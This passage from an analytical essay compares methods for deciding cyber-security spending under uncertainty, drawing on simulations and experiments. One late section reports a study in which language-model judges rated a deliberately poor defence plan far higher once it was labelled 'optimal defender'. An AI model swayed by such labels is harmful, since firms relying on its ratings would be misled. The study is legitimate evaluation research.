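RDM covers the whole set of futures, so it avoids Sniedovich's objection about locality. At the same $900,000 limit, the backups ranked higher under info-gap theory, but the sign-in package fails in fewer of these futures. The sign-in package's advantage depends on which futures the firm includes. Over the staff's original ranges, the two packages fail almost equally often, each in between 2% and 3% of futures. These percentages are shares of a list that the analyst made, and they can be treated as probabilities only if somebody can defend how the analyst sampled the futures. The conditions for failure are more dependable because they follow from the cost formula. A wider sample cannot account for what the model leaves out, such as attackers who change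 their methods in response to the firm's controls.

Very little evidence has been published on RDM in cyber security. In a five-page conference paper, *Prescriptive Analytics-based Robust Decision-making Model for Cyber Disaster Risk Reduction*, Ponnoly, Puthenveetil and D'Urso (2024) propose using the method to reduce the risk of cyber disasters. They identify obtaining reliable inputs as the main difficulty and suggest doing so through large-scale data analysis, Monte Carlo simulation and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Their abstract reports no test of the model on an organisation's decisions. Seeking reliable inputs also partly conflicts with the logic of RDM, which is attractive because it can work without reliable predictions.

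The method has a longer track record in other fields. Lempert demonstrates it on climate policy, where it helps to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, but he says the effectiveness of such decision tools still needs more extensive evaluation.

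## When does it pay to wait, measure first or spend in stages?

Under an adaptive plan, the firm makes some purchases now and leaves others for later. It could also pay for a test before buying anything, or wait. Each option costs money or leaves the firm exposed for longer, so it is worthwhile only if what the firm learns could change what it buys.

### What a measurement is worth

The *value of information* is the amount by which better knowledge lowers the expected cost of the plan a firm chooses. Suppose the example firm could find out exactly what share of attacks would still succeed with the sign-in package. Under the simulation's independent uniform distributions, the expected loss with no package averages $568,750 a year. Without further information, the firm buys the sign-in package because the backups cost more on average, at $434,375.

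If the package's true remaining fraction is r, its average cost is $80,000 + r × $568,750. This exceeds the cost of the backups when r is above 0.623. Since r lies between 0.20 and 0.75, the probability of this is (0.75 − 0.623)/0.55, or about 23%. The firm would then buy the backups instead, and would save between nothing (at r = 0.623) and $72,000 (at r = 0.75), or $36,000 on average. The value of the information is therefore

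0.23 × $36,000 = about $8,300 a year

In the other 77% of cases, the firm learns that the sign-in package was the right choice and saves nothing. It should pay at most $8,300 for a perfect test whose result stays valid for one year, or about $25,000 if the result stays valid for three, and less for an imperfect test.

Knowing both the chance of attack and the loss is worth only about $2,800 a year. At its average remaining fraction, the sign-in package always beats the backups, and it beats buying nothing unless the expected loss is below $152,000. In the roughly 11% of cases where it is, the firm saves about $26,000 on average by buying nothing. These two parameters account for about two thirds of the variance in the package's expected cost, so a manager who commissioned research on the most uncertain numbers would study them, even though the results would rarely change the decision.

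Knowing all three numbers is worth nearly $16,000, more than the two separate values combined, because a weak sign-in package does the most harm when attacks are frequent and costly. These figures depend on the assumed distributions. For example, if the staff could already rule out a remaining fraction above 0.62, testing that fraction alone would be worth nothing.

### The option to wait

A firm can get some information just by waiting, without running a test. A *real option* is the opportunity, but not the obligation, to make, postpone or abandon an investment. A firm that buys now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out that loss.

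Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and saves $200,000 in its first year. After that it saves either $50,000 or $350,000 a year for ever, with equal probability. The firm will learn which at the end of the first year, whether or not it has bought the safeguard. The expected saving is therefore $200,000 every year. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year, so $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. At that rate the expected savings are worth $2 million today, and buying now has a net value of $1.00 million.

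If the firm waits a year, it buys the safeguard only if the savings turn out to be $350,000 a year. Those savings would then be worth $3.5 million, or $2.5 million after subtracting the purchase price. The chance of this is 50%, so with the gain discounted one year at 10%, waiting is worth 0.5 × $2.5 million / 1.1 = $1.14 million today.

Waiting is therefore better by $136,000, even though the safeguard is worth twice its price today. By waiting, the firm loses first-year savings with a present value of $182,000, but it gains $227,000 by avoiding a possible bad purchase and $91,000 by paying a year later.

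Buying now is better if the first-year savings exceed $350,000, so a firm already under heavy attack has less reason to wait. It is also better if the supplier will buy the safeguard back after a year for more than $800,000, because the firm can then undo most of a mistake. The example firm likewise has little to gain by waiting, because it pays for its packages yearly and can drop either one. A year's delay would cost it the expected saving without protecting it from a lasting error.

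In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) return to an example that Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn published in 2003, which was apparently the first application of real options to cyber security. A hypothetical company can hire consultants for the rest of the year for a non-refundable $1 million. The consultants would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month. The two amounts are equally likely, and the company will learn which is correct after one month. Hiring the consultants now has an expected net saving of $440,000. Waiting a month and hiring them only if the higher figure is correct has an expected net saving of $600,000, so the option to wait is worth $160,000.

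The 2015 version adds a group of firms that share information about attacks. The group's experience gives the company a signal of which case it is in, with 85% accuracy. If the signal is favourable, the company hires the consultants at once, and if not, it waits out the month. Its expected saving rises to $646,000, so the signal is worth $46,000. A signal with less than about 72% accuracy would be worth nothing, because the company would do better to ignore it and wait.

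*Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon's 2007 testimony to a committee of the US Congress, presented waiting as a partial answer to the difficulty of estimating what security saves. Firms do seem to wait. In case studies of Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, Gordon and colleagues found that firms sharply increased their security spending immediately after a major breach. Target, for instance, brought forward a planned $100 million investment in chip cards and card readers. But firms that had merely neglected security would probably have reacted in the same way, so the cases don't show that the earlier delay was sensible. Customers also bear some of the losses from delay, so a firm that considers only its own losses will wait too long from their point of view.

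The 2003 example favours waiting because a single month settles the question, but serious attacks are too rare for a month to be enough. If the example firm thought yearly chances of 0.05 and 0.30 equally likely, a year without an attack would lower the probability that the higher figure was right only from 50% to 42%. The firm would have gone a year without protection and would still not know which package to buy.

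### Waiting for costs to settle or better controls to appear

Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags (2017), in *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, criticise the 2003 example for treating the decision as a single event, and the 2015 version for ignoring the possibility that better controls will appear while the firm waits. In their model, the cost of attacks rises and falls at random, and new controls become available at random times. The firm can shut down the operation under attack, either permanently or until it has installed a new control.

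Without the prospect of a new control, the firm should close for good when the cost of attacks reaches

threshold = [β/(β − 1)] × break-even cost

where the break-even cost is the point at which a firm that ignored uncertainty would close. The number β depends on the discount rate and on how the cost grows and fluctuates. It is always above 1, so the firm should tolerate a cost above break-even before closing. In their numerical example the break-even cost is 27 units. Their formula gives a threshold of 36 if the cost has a volatility of 10% a year, and 45 if it has a volatility of 20%. The more the cost fluctuates, the more likely it is that a high cost will prove temporary, while closure is permanent.

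If a firm may be able to install a new control and reopen, it should suspend operations sooner, because suspension need not be final. A bank might take an online service down for a week to repair it under attacks too mild to justify abandoning it. Chronopoulos and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration. A smoothly drifting cost also poorly describes ransomware, where a firm may lose nothing for years and then several million dollars in a day.

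### Buying in stages

A firm that waits can learn how attacks are changing, but it learns little about how well a control would work on its own network. It may have to install part of the control to find that out.

Suppose the firm considering the $1 million safeguard can learn the later savings only by using it. The firm then learns nothing by waiting a year, and waiting is worth $0.91 million, less than the $1.00 million from buying at once. But the firm could instead install a fifth of the safeguard for $200,000, receive a fifth of the savings, and buy the rest a year later only if the savings turn out to be high. This is worth $1.11 million. The firm could pay up to $109,000 extra to set up this pilot and still do at least as well as by buying everything now.

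But a pilot can be misleading. If the firm protects one office in five, attackers may move to the other four. The protected office will have fewer break-ins than the rest, even if the safeguard would stop far fewer attacks once every office had it. The firm also needs to see enough attempted attacks during the pilot to learn from them. Chronopoulos and colleagues describe a model by Herath and Herath that recommends buying an intrusion detection system in stages and reassessing its performance before each new investment. Herath and Herath tested it with real data on email and spam, which arrive in large enough numbers for a firm to learn quickly. For rarer attacks, a firm can run simulations, such as sending test phishing emails or hiring a team to try to break in.

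### Spending that follows the attacks

A firm can also adjust its spending continuously, as in the version of the Gordon-Loeb model by Callegaro and colleagues. They assume that attacks come in clusters, as happens when criminals share a newly discovered flaw. Each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while:

attacks per year = 27 + 9 × [sum over past attacks of e^(−15t)]

where t is the time in years since each attack. (Mathematicians call this a *Hawkes process*.) One attack therefore raises the yearly rate by 9, and half of that increase disappears within about 17 days. On average the firm faces about 60 attacks a year. Without further investment 65% of them succeed, at an average cost of $10,000 each. Security also becomes obsolete, losing about 18% of its strength a year unless the firm renews it.

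The best responsive plan reduces the expected loss from $395,000 to $142,000 a year. Its net benefit is 15% higher than that of the best constant rate of spending if the firm starts with almost no added security, and 2.6% higher if it starts with a lot.

Little of this gain seems to come from reacting to attacks. Callegaro and colleagues also tested schedules that ignore clustering and set in advance how spending will vary over the year. When the schedule assumed the correct average number of attacks, and the firm started with no added security, the responsive plan was only 0.04% to 0.6% better. Most of the advantage over constant spending must therefore come from spending more at the start of the year, when the protection has the most time to reduce losses. When the schedule instead assumed 27 attacks a year, the responsive plan was 7.6% to 11.4% better, so estimating the average attack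 rate correctly matters much more than responding to each cluster.

Callegaro and colleagues explain that the gain is small because their model counts only average losses. A firm that could survive one breach but not five in a month would have more reason to react. They also assume that a breach costs no more during a cluster than at other times, and they accept that this may be unrealistic.

### Learning where the attacks come from

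A firm can also learn from attacks where it is weak. In the *iterated weakest link*, a model by Böhme and Moore, a defender faces several threats and decides in each round which to protect against. The attacker knows how much each attack would cost and uses the cheapest one the defender hasn't protected against. The defender is unsure of these costs, but learns from every attack which link was the weakest.

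This happened with British payment cards. After banks secured shops and cash machines with chip cards, criminals used cloned cards at foreign machines that lacked the protection. Fraud on purchases made without presenting a card also rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then introduced card readers that check a customer's PIN for online transactions.

Suppose a firm has five weaknesses, each of which costs $100,000 to fix. Attackers would find only two worth exploiting, but the firm doesn't know which two. Fixing all five costs $500,000. If each attack costs the firm $100,000, it is cheaper to wait, suffer two attacks and fix the two weaknesses they reveal, for a total of $400,000. Waiting stops being cheaper if the cost of each attack rises to $150,000, or if the cost of each repair does because the firm has to rebuild a working system.

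If the firm knew in advance which two weaknesses mattered, it would spend only $200,000, so it could pay up to $200,000 for a test that identified them. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model by adding spending on secure software engineering before a product is in use. This spending reduces the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities and makes attacks more expensive.

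### How well can a purely reactive defender do?

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves that a defender who reacts to attacks can do almost as well as the best fixed plan, even without knowing at the start the system's weaknesses or what the attacker wants. The proof applies to a more careful strategy than chasing the last bug, which is how security professionals often dismiss reacting to attacks.

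In this model, the defender divides a fixed budget among the steps of an attack graph. Each dollar spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker to use, but no amount blocks it completely. In every round, the defender divides the budget, and the attacker, who need not be rational, sees the division and chooses a route. The defender then learns which steps the attacker took.

The defender gives each step a weight, multiplies the weight whenever an attack uses that step, and divides the budget in proportion to the weights, with nothing for steps that no attacker has used. If the multiplier is 1.5, a step used in two attacks has a weight of 2.25 and a step used in one has a weight of 1.5, so they receive 60% and 40% of the budget. The multiplier shrinks as attacks accumulate, so the defender doesn't overreact to the latest one.

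Barth and colleagues compare the attacker's average profit against this defender with the profit against the best fixed plan. If all steps are equally hard to defend, and a dollar of defence costs the attacker a dollar, the difference per attack is at most

B × [√(ln n / 2T) + (ln n + 1)/T]

where B is the budget, n is the number of steps and T is the number of attacks so far. For a graph with 20 steps, the limit is 79% of the budget after 10 attacks, 16% after 100 and 4% after 1,000.

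They proved a similar result for the attacker's return, meaning total gains divided by total costs. If three of the 20 steps lead out from the attacker's starting point, their formula guarantees a return within 10% of the best fixed plan's return only after about 276,000 attacks. That is the worst case, and the method may need far fewer attacks in practice, but it clearly suits payment fraud or password guessing better than ransomware.

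The reactive defender can also do better than a planner who misjudges the attacker. Suppose ten systems look equally attractive but only one holds anything of value to the attacker. A planner who doesn't know which one it is has to spread the budget evenly across all ten, and the attacker's return is ten times as high as it would be if the planner knew. The reactive defender sees which system the attacker chooses and moves the budget there.

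Besides a large number of attacks, the result requires that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can see how each attack happened, and that it can move money between defences without penalty. Barth and colleagues also measure success by what the attacker gains, which can differ greatly from what the firm loses. For example, a criminal who collects a $100,000 ransom may have caused $2 million of disruption.

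Ransomware can violate all of these conditions. A firm that could not survive a $6 million loss would have no chance to use what it learned from one. Even a firm that survives may react too slowly. A new sign-in system that takes six months to install will arrive long after a cluster of attacks that fades in weeks. A firm that revised its budget once a year could hardly have kept up with the rise in attacks in autumn 2026. Barth and colleagues therefore recommend a reactive approach only for parts of a business where losses are survivable and money is easy to move. They advise managers to invest in monitoring and in the ability to install fixes quickly, and to consider all past attacks but give older ones less weight.

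### Dividing money between prevention and response

Reacting to an attack also depends on noticing it, and detection systems miss some intrusions and raise false alarms. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) studies a defender who spends part of a budget protecting computers before an attack and the rest cleaning them up afterwards. An alarm on each computer indicates whether an intruder has taken it over. The defender combines the alarm with the prior probability of a break-in to decide where to spend the clean-up money.

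Suppose intruders have taken over 10 of a firm's 100 computers. Alarms go off on 90% of these and on 10% of the healthy ones, so the firm gets nine true alarms and nine false ones. If its staff have time to clean ten computers, they will find an average of one compromised computer by choosing at random, five by choosing from those with alarms, and all ten if the alarms are perfect.

Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues found that a defender with better alarms should spend more on prevention and less on response. Better alarms make response more effective, because a firm that knows which computers to clean wastes less of its clean-up money. It can then move some of that money to prevention. The formal proof is rather loose, because it relies mainly on how the defender's beliefs change when an alarm sounds and barely covers what happens when none does, but their numerical tests show the same pattern.

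Alarms were most valuable against unlikely but plausible threats. In a test with two computers and perfect alarms, the benefit was greatest when the chance of a break-in was about 10%. If a computer is nearly certain to be broken into, the defender will prepare to clean it up anyway, so the alarm changes little.

The model treats the quality of the alarms as fixed and leaves out their price, so it cannot show whether a firm should buy better ones. It therefore doesn't conflict with Paul and Wang's case for moving money from prevention to detection and containment. It also assumes that break-ins are independent, that attackers don't adapt to the defences, and that the firm knows how often its alarms are wrong. A firm can estimate the false alarm rate from its own records, but it can measure how often its alarms miss intrusions only by staging some intrusions itself.

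## Do these methods choose better than single-number assessment or unaided judgement?

Researchers have tested these methods mainly in simulations, where they know the true values and can calculate how well each plan would do. Two of these studies compared plans made with and without allowing for uncertainty. In one, allowing for uncertainty changed which controls the firm bought but hardly changed the damage it suffered. In the other, it lowered average risk by roughly 6% to 12%. In other experiments, managers, students or language models made the choice.

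### Different controls, similar damage

Fielder and colleagues tested their two-stage method, which works with whole distributions of losses, on a case with 10 controls and 13 vulnerabilities. They tried five budgets and raised the uncertainty from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. For each combination they found the best set of controls and recorded the expected damage on a 100-point scale.

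| Budget | Expected damage | Controls chosen at every level of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mostly 35 to 45 | 1 and 3 |
| 10 | 26 to 29 | 1 and 3 |
| 15 | 19 to 22 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 20 | Varied by less than 1 point | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 25 | 13.2 to 14.2 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

With 5% uncertainty, the best plan at every budget was the same as with no uncertainty. With 10%, it changed at one of the five budgets, and with 20%, it changed at all five. Most of the changes were small. At a budget of 10, for example, the best plan always included controls 1 and 3, but the third control was number 9 when uncertainty was low, number 7 at 15% and 20%, and number 10 at 25%.

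Mean damage with and without uncertainty never differed by more than one standard deviation. Fielder and colleagues conclude that uncertainty changes the strategy but does not significantly affect the final loss. However, one standard deviation is a loose test. At a budget of 10, the means differed by up to 2 points, about 7% of the damage, which a firm with large losses would notice. At a budget of 25, the largest difference was only 0.4 points.

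The experiment was also likely to find only a small effect, because its errors were centred on the assumed values. Suppose a plan uses four controls and the firm misjudges the effectiveness of each by 10 percentage points. If each error is equally likely to go either way, they partly cancel, and the average error is typically 5 points. If suppliers have overstated all four, a case the experiment doesn't cover, the average error is the full 10 points.

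The researchers also chose a new plan for each level of uncertainty. A manager risks choosing the plan that looks best with exact numbers when those numbers are wrong, and the researchers did not test how well such a plan would do. Their result therefore shows that several different plans can be about equally good, but not that a firm can safely ignore uncertainty when it chooses one.

### A direct test on attack graphs

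Zhang and Malacaria tested how the single-number plan performs when its numbers are wrong. They generated four sets of 20 random attack graphs, with 50 or 100 nodes in 3 to 10 layers. Each control had a remaining fraction between 0.2 and 0.6, and the budget covered 70% of the controls' total cost. The true values could be up to 50% above or below the mid-points.

For each graph, the researchers used 500 random scenarios to make plans with the robust methods. They then drew 1,000 new scenarios and calculated each plan's average risk, meaning the attacker's chance of success on the best route. They compared every plan with the mid-point plan, which was the single-number plan in this test.

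| How the planner chose | Average risk compared with the mid-point plan |
|---|---|
| Min-product (lowest product of risks over the scenarios) | 5.8% to 11.6% lower |
| Minmax regret (smallest largest regret) | 5.7% to 9.9% lower |
| Best plan if every control is at its strongest | From 0.1% lower to 15% higher |
| Best plan if every control is at its weakest | 8.9% to 39.1% higher |
| Strongest controls, wherever they are in the network | 187% to 1,528% higher |
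| Random choice | 214% to 2,811% higher |

The largest percentages exaggerate a little, because each is an average over 20 graphs and a few graphs with very low risk can dominate it. In a direct comparison of average risks, the planner who bought the strongest controls faced three to six times the risk of the mid-point planner. Buying the strongest controls was hardly better than choosing at random, and in one of the four sets it was worse. A strong control does not help if the attacker can take a route that avoids it.

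The robust methods save much less money than a planner loses by buying the strongest controls regardless of their position in the network. Suppose a firm faces one such attack a year and a success costs $2 million. Compared with the mid-point plan, min-product would save the firm between about $6,000 and $36,000 a year, while buying the strongest controls regardless of position would cost it between about $180,000 and $850,000 more a year. A firm without a map of its network should therefore draw one before choosing a robust method.

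### Why pessimism did badly

A planner who assumes that every control is at its weakest follows the worst-case rule, since no scenario could be worse for any plan. This planner did worse than the mid-point planner in all four sets, probably because assuming the weakest values makes moderately good controls look almost worthless.

Suppose a firm has two units to spend. It could buy two controls that protect different steps of the same route, cost one unit each and each leave 0.6 of the risk at the mid-point estimate. It could instead spend both units on a single control with a mid-point of 0.4. The pair is the better purchase because it leaves 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the risk on average. With 50% uncertainty, a pessimist assumes that each of the pair leaves 0.9 and the single control leaves 0.6. The pair then seems to leave 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the pessimist buys the single control and faces 11%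 more risk on average.

The figure is similar in the running example, where the backups, which the worst-case rule selects, cost 24% more on average than the sign-in package under uniform distributions. But the worst-case rule is designed to protect against the worst case rather than to improve the average. A firm that could not survive the worst case might accept the extra cost, and Zhang and Malacaria's comparison doesn't measure what it would get in return. Minmax regret also protects against an extreme, so it isn't surprising that min-product did slightly better.

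### How much robustness adds

An attacker takes whichever route through an attack graph turns out to be easiest, so errors in the estimates don't cancel as they do in an average. Suppose a plan leaves two routes open, each with a mid-point success probability of 0.40. A planner who uses only the mid-points puts the risk at 0.40. If the true values can be up to 10% higher or lower, the average risk is 0.413, and with a range of 50% either way it is 0.467. A robust planner allows for this by buying extra protection on routes that look safe enough at the mid-points.

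This helps to explain why the two studies differ. When the ranges are narrow, the same plan is usually best across the whole range, as at 5% uncertainty in Fielder and colleagues' tests, so a robust method cannot improve on it. A robust method can help more when the ranges are wide, but Zhang and Malacaria ran their main comparison only at 50% uncertainty, so they did not measure how quickly the benefit grows. Both studies suggest that uncertainty affects what to buy more than it affects the total damage. Paul and Wang's finding that doubts about prevention shifted the best mix of safeguards is consistent with this.

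Part of the benefit may also come from spending money that the mid-point planner leaves unspent, as in the earlier database example. In Zhang and Malacaria's example of a household buying smart lamps and thermostats, the limit on the inconvenience that controls could cause ranged from 2 to 8 units. Min-product lowered the average risk by 7% to 19% compared with the mid-point plan, although both methods chose the same bundle of devices at every limit.

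The mid-point plan did not use its full allowance at four of the seven limits. Min-product's advantage was 11% to 19% at those four limits, and 7% to 13% where both plans used their full allowance.

All of these gains were measured on the assumption that the ranges are right. Zhang and Malacaria drew the 1,000 test scenarios from the same ranges as the 500 planning scenarios, so the robust plans were never tested on values outside those ranges. If a firm believes that a control leaves between 0.1 and 0.3 of the risk and it really leaves 0.5, the simulation does not show how well the plan would do.

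Work outside cyber security suggests that a robust plan can still do well in that situation, but without its guarantee. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) tested robust plans on a problem similar to buying controls, in which the planner must meet a requirement with the cheapest set of 50 items. The uncertainty sets that led to good results on new data contained none of the past observations used to build them, so the guarantee did not apply to the test cases. The only notable benefit of enlarging the set was that results varied less from case to case.

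### How well do people judge?

A single-number assessment usually starts from somebody's judgement, and people in the field disagree widely. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, asked 50 security and IT professionals to rate the risk in 18 descriptions of a company's controls, from 0 to 10. One described regular, securely stored backups from which the company could restore critical data within eight hours. Its average rating was 3.8, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Across all 18 descriptions, the average was 3.6 and the standard deviation was also 2.4, so two professionals picked at random would typically differ by more than two points.

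Five language models rated the same descriptions only 1.9 on average, although they mostly agreed with the people about which were riskier. Nobody knows the true risk in these descriptions, so the difference could mean that the models underestimate risk, as Pinto and colleagues conclude, but it could equally mean that the people overestimated it.

*Decision-making and biases in cybersecurity capability development* (Jalali, Siegel and Madnick, 2018) studied whether experience leads to better spending, which ratings alone don't show. Each player in a computer game ran a company's security for five simulated years, aiming to finish with the highest total profit. Every year the player could put up to 5% of the IT budget into each of prevention, detection and response. Spending reduced profit at once, but the protection took time to build up. Five attacks hit the company in every game.

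The players were 38 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience and 29 master's students with none. They could play as many games as they liked in ten minutes with attacks of fixed timing and size, and then in another ten minutes with random attacks. They completed 1,479 games, and the two groups' best scores did not differ significantly at either stage. Scores varied widely within both groups, and almost twice as much when the attacks were random.

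This is fairly weak evidence that experience doesn't help. With groups of this size, a standard test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. The students also played more games, a median of 12 at each stage compared with about 9 for the professionals. Their extra chances to record a high score could have hidden a small advantage for the professionals.

Jalali and colleagues also report that professionals who played more games scored better, with correlations of 0.35 for fixed attacks and 0.32 for random ones, and they recommend such games as training. But the best of 12 attempts will usually beat the best of six even if the player learns nothing. The students' correlations were slightly higher, at 0.39 and 0.34, but not statistically significant.

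The six professionals who improved fastest against fixed attacks fell a long way down the ranking when the attacks became random. They seem to have learned the pattern of attacks rather than how to cope with uncertainty. Some fall would be expected, because people at the top of a ranking tend to drop back when luck plays a part, but the six fastest-improving students fell much less.

The game rewards early spending because all five attacks are certain to come. A real firm might go five years without a serious attack, which would make delay look wise. No player used a robust method or a single-number assessment, so the experiment cannot show whether a method would have done better than the players. It does suggest that a firm shouldn't treat a manager's years of experience as a substitute for working through the numbers.

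### Language models as planners

Malacaria and Zhang made a closer comparison in August 2026, with language models in place of managers. They built seven attack graphs from documented threats, including ransomware, theft of payment card data and an attack on an industrial control system. Four models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) chose controls for each graph at three or four budgets. The researchers gave the models the graph, the costs, and ratings of high, medium or low for each control's effectiveness and for the confidence in that estimate. They then converted these ratings into numbers, calculated the risk each plan left, and compared it with the lowest achievable risk.

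On the four simpler graphs, all four models came close to the best plan. On the other three, which had 15 to 30 nodes, their plans were clearly worse than the best one. The models generally did better than two simple rules, which were to buy the strongest controls and to buy the controls that protect the most steps. This is a good result, since the models were not given the numbers used to score their plans. The optimiser had a built-in advantage because the researchers measured success with the formula it minimised.

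The models were less reliable when they judged plans. A panel of four models rated eight anonymous plans for each graph and budget on a six-point scale. The best plan averaged 4.82 and a deliberately poor one averaged 1.76. The ratings followed calculated risk closely on the smallest graph, with a rank correlation of −0.87 (−1 would mean that lower risk always earned a higher rating), but the correlation was only −0.27 on the largest graph. Of the four models' plans, Claude's were the closest to the best in calculated risk but received the lowest average rating.

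When the researchers labelled the poor plan "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44. In 26% of cases, the mislabelled plan scored higher than the best plan had scored without a label. The instructions told the panel to judge plans by how much they reduced risk. When the researchers left that out, the share rose to 43%, and when they also asked for numerical scores instead of verbal grades, it reached 71%. A firm that asks a language model to compare suppliers' proposals should therefore remove the names and sales language first.

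The models also need information about how the network is connected. When the researchers hid the graph and the names of the controls, the panel gave its highest average rating, 5.42, to the plan to buy the strongest controls. The best plan averaged 4.31. In Zhang and Malacaria's simulations, buying the strongest controls at least roughly tripled the average risk.

A model's departure from the calculated optimum may sometimes be justified. In the payment card case, the panel's numerical scores favoured a plan with point-to-point encryption, which scrambles card details from the moment a customer presents the card. That control did not cover the routes in the graph particularly well, but it is widely regarded as a strong defence against this kind of theft. The panel may have ignored the problem it was given, or the graph may have left out part of the control's value. A manager who sees such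 a disagreement should check the graph before rejecting either plan.

The models did better when they wrote a program to find the plan. Malacaria and Zhang asked each of the four for such a program and ran it on 36 random graphs. Whenever a program finished, it found a plan with the lowest possible risk. ChatGPT's program ran out of time on one graph and Gemini's on seven. The other two took about eight times as long as a specialised program on large graphs. That delay hardly matters for a firm with a small network, and a label cannot change which plan the program chooses.

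The panel included ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models have since appeared and probably choose better plans on complex graphs, but they may be just as easy to mislead with a label. A firm can test this by submitting the same plan twice under different names.

### Evidence from real firms

No published field study seems to have compared the losses of firms that used robust methods with those of similar firms that did not. Fielder and colleagues leave a realistic case study and a comparison with expert judgement to future work. Malacaria and Zhang consider it infeasible to check a chosen plan directly against real outcomes. The nearest evidence is a 2014 study of the healthcare sector by Kwon and Johnson, which Jalali and colleagues cite as showing that investing before an attack is more cost-effective than reacting to one and reduces failures. That study compares when organisations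 invested, so it doesn't show whether robust methods choose better controls.

A field trial could compare the planning methods without measuring any individual control. Researchers would assign the methods to firms at random and count successful attacks, but they would need many firms. Suppose firms using the single-number plan have a 0.10 chance of a successful attack each year, and a robust plan lowers that by a tenth, about the gain in the simulations, to 0.09. Researchers would need about 13,500 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year.

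A trial of whether firms should consider their network's layout would be much easier. If ignoring it raised the chance of a successful attack from 0.10 to 0.30, as the simulations suggest it might, about 60 firms in each group would be enough. Researchers could also hire testers to attack copies of the same network under different plans. This would give results without waiting for real attacks, but only for the kinds of attack the testers thought to try.
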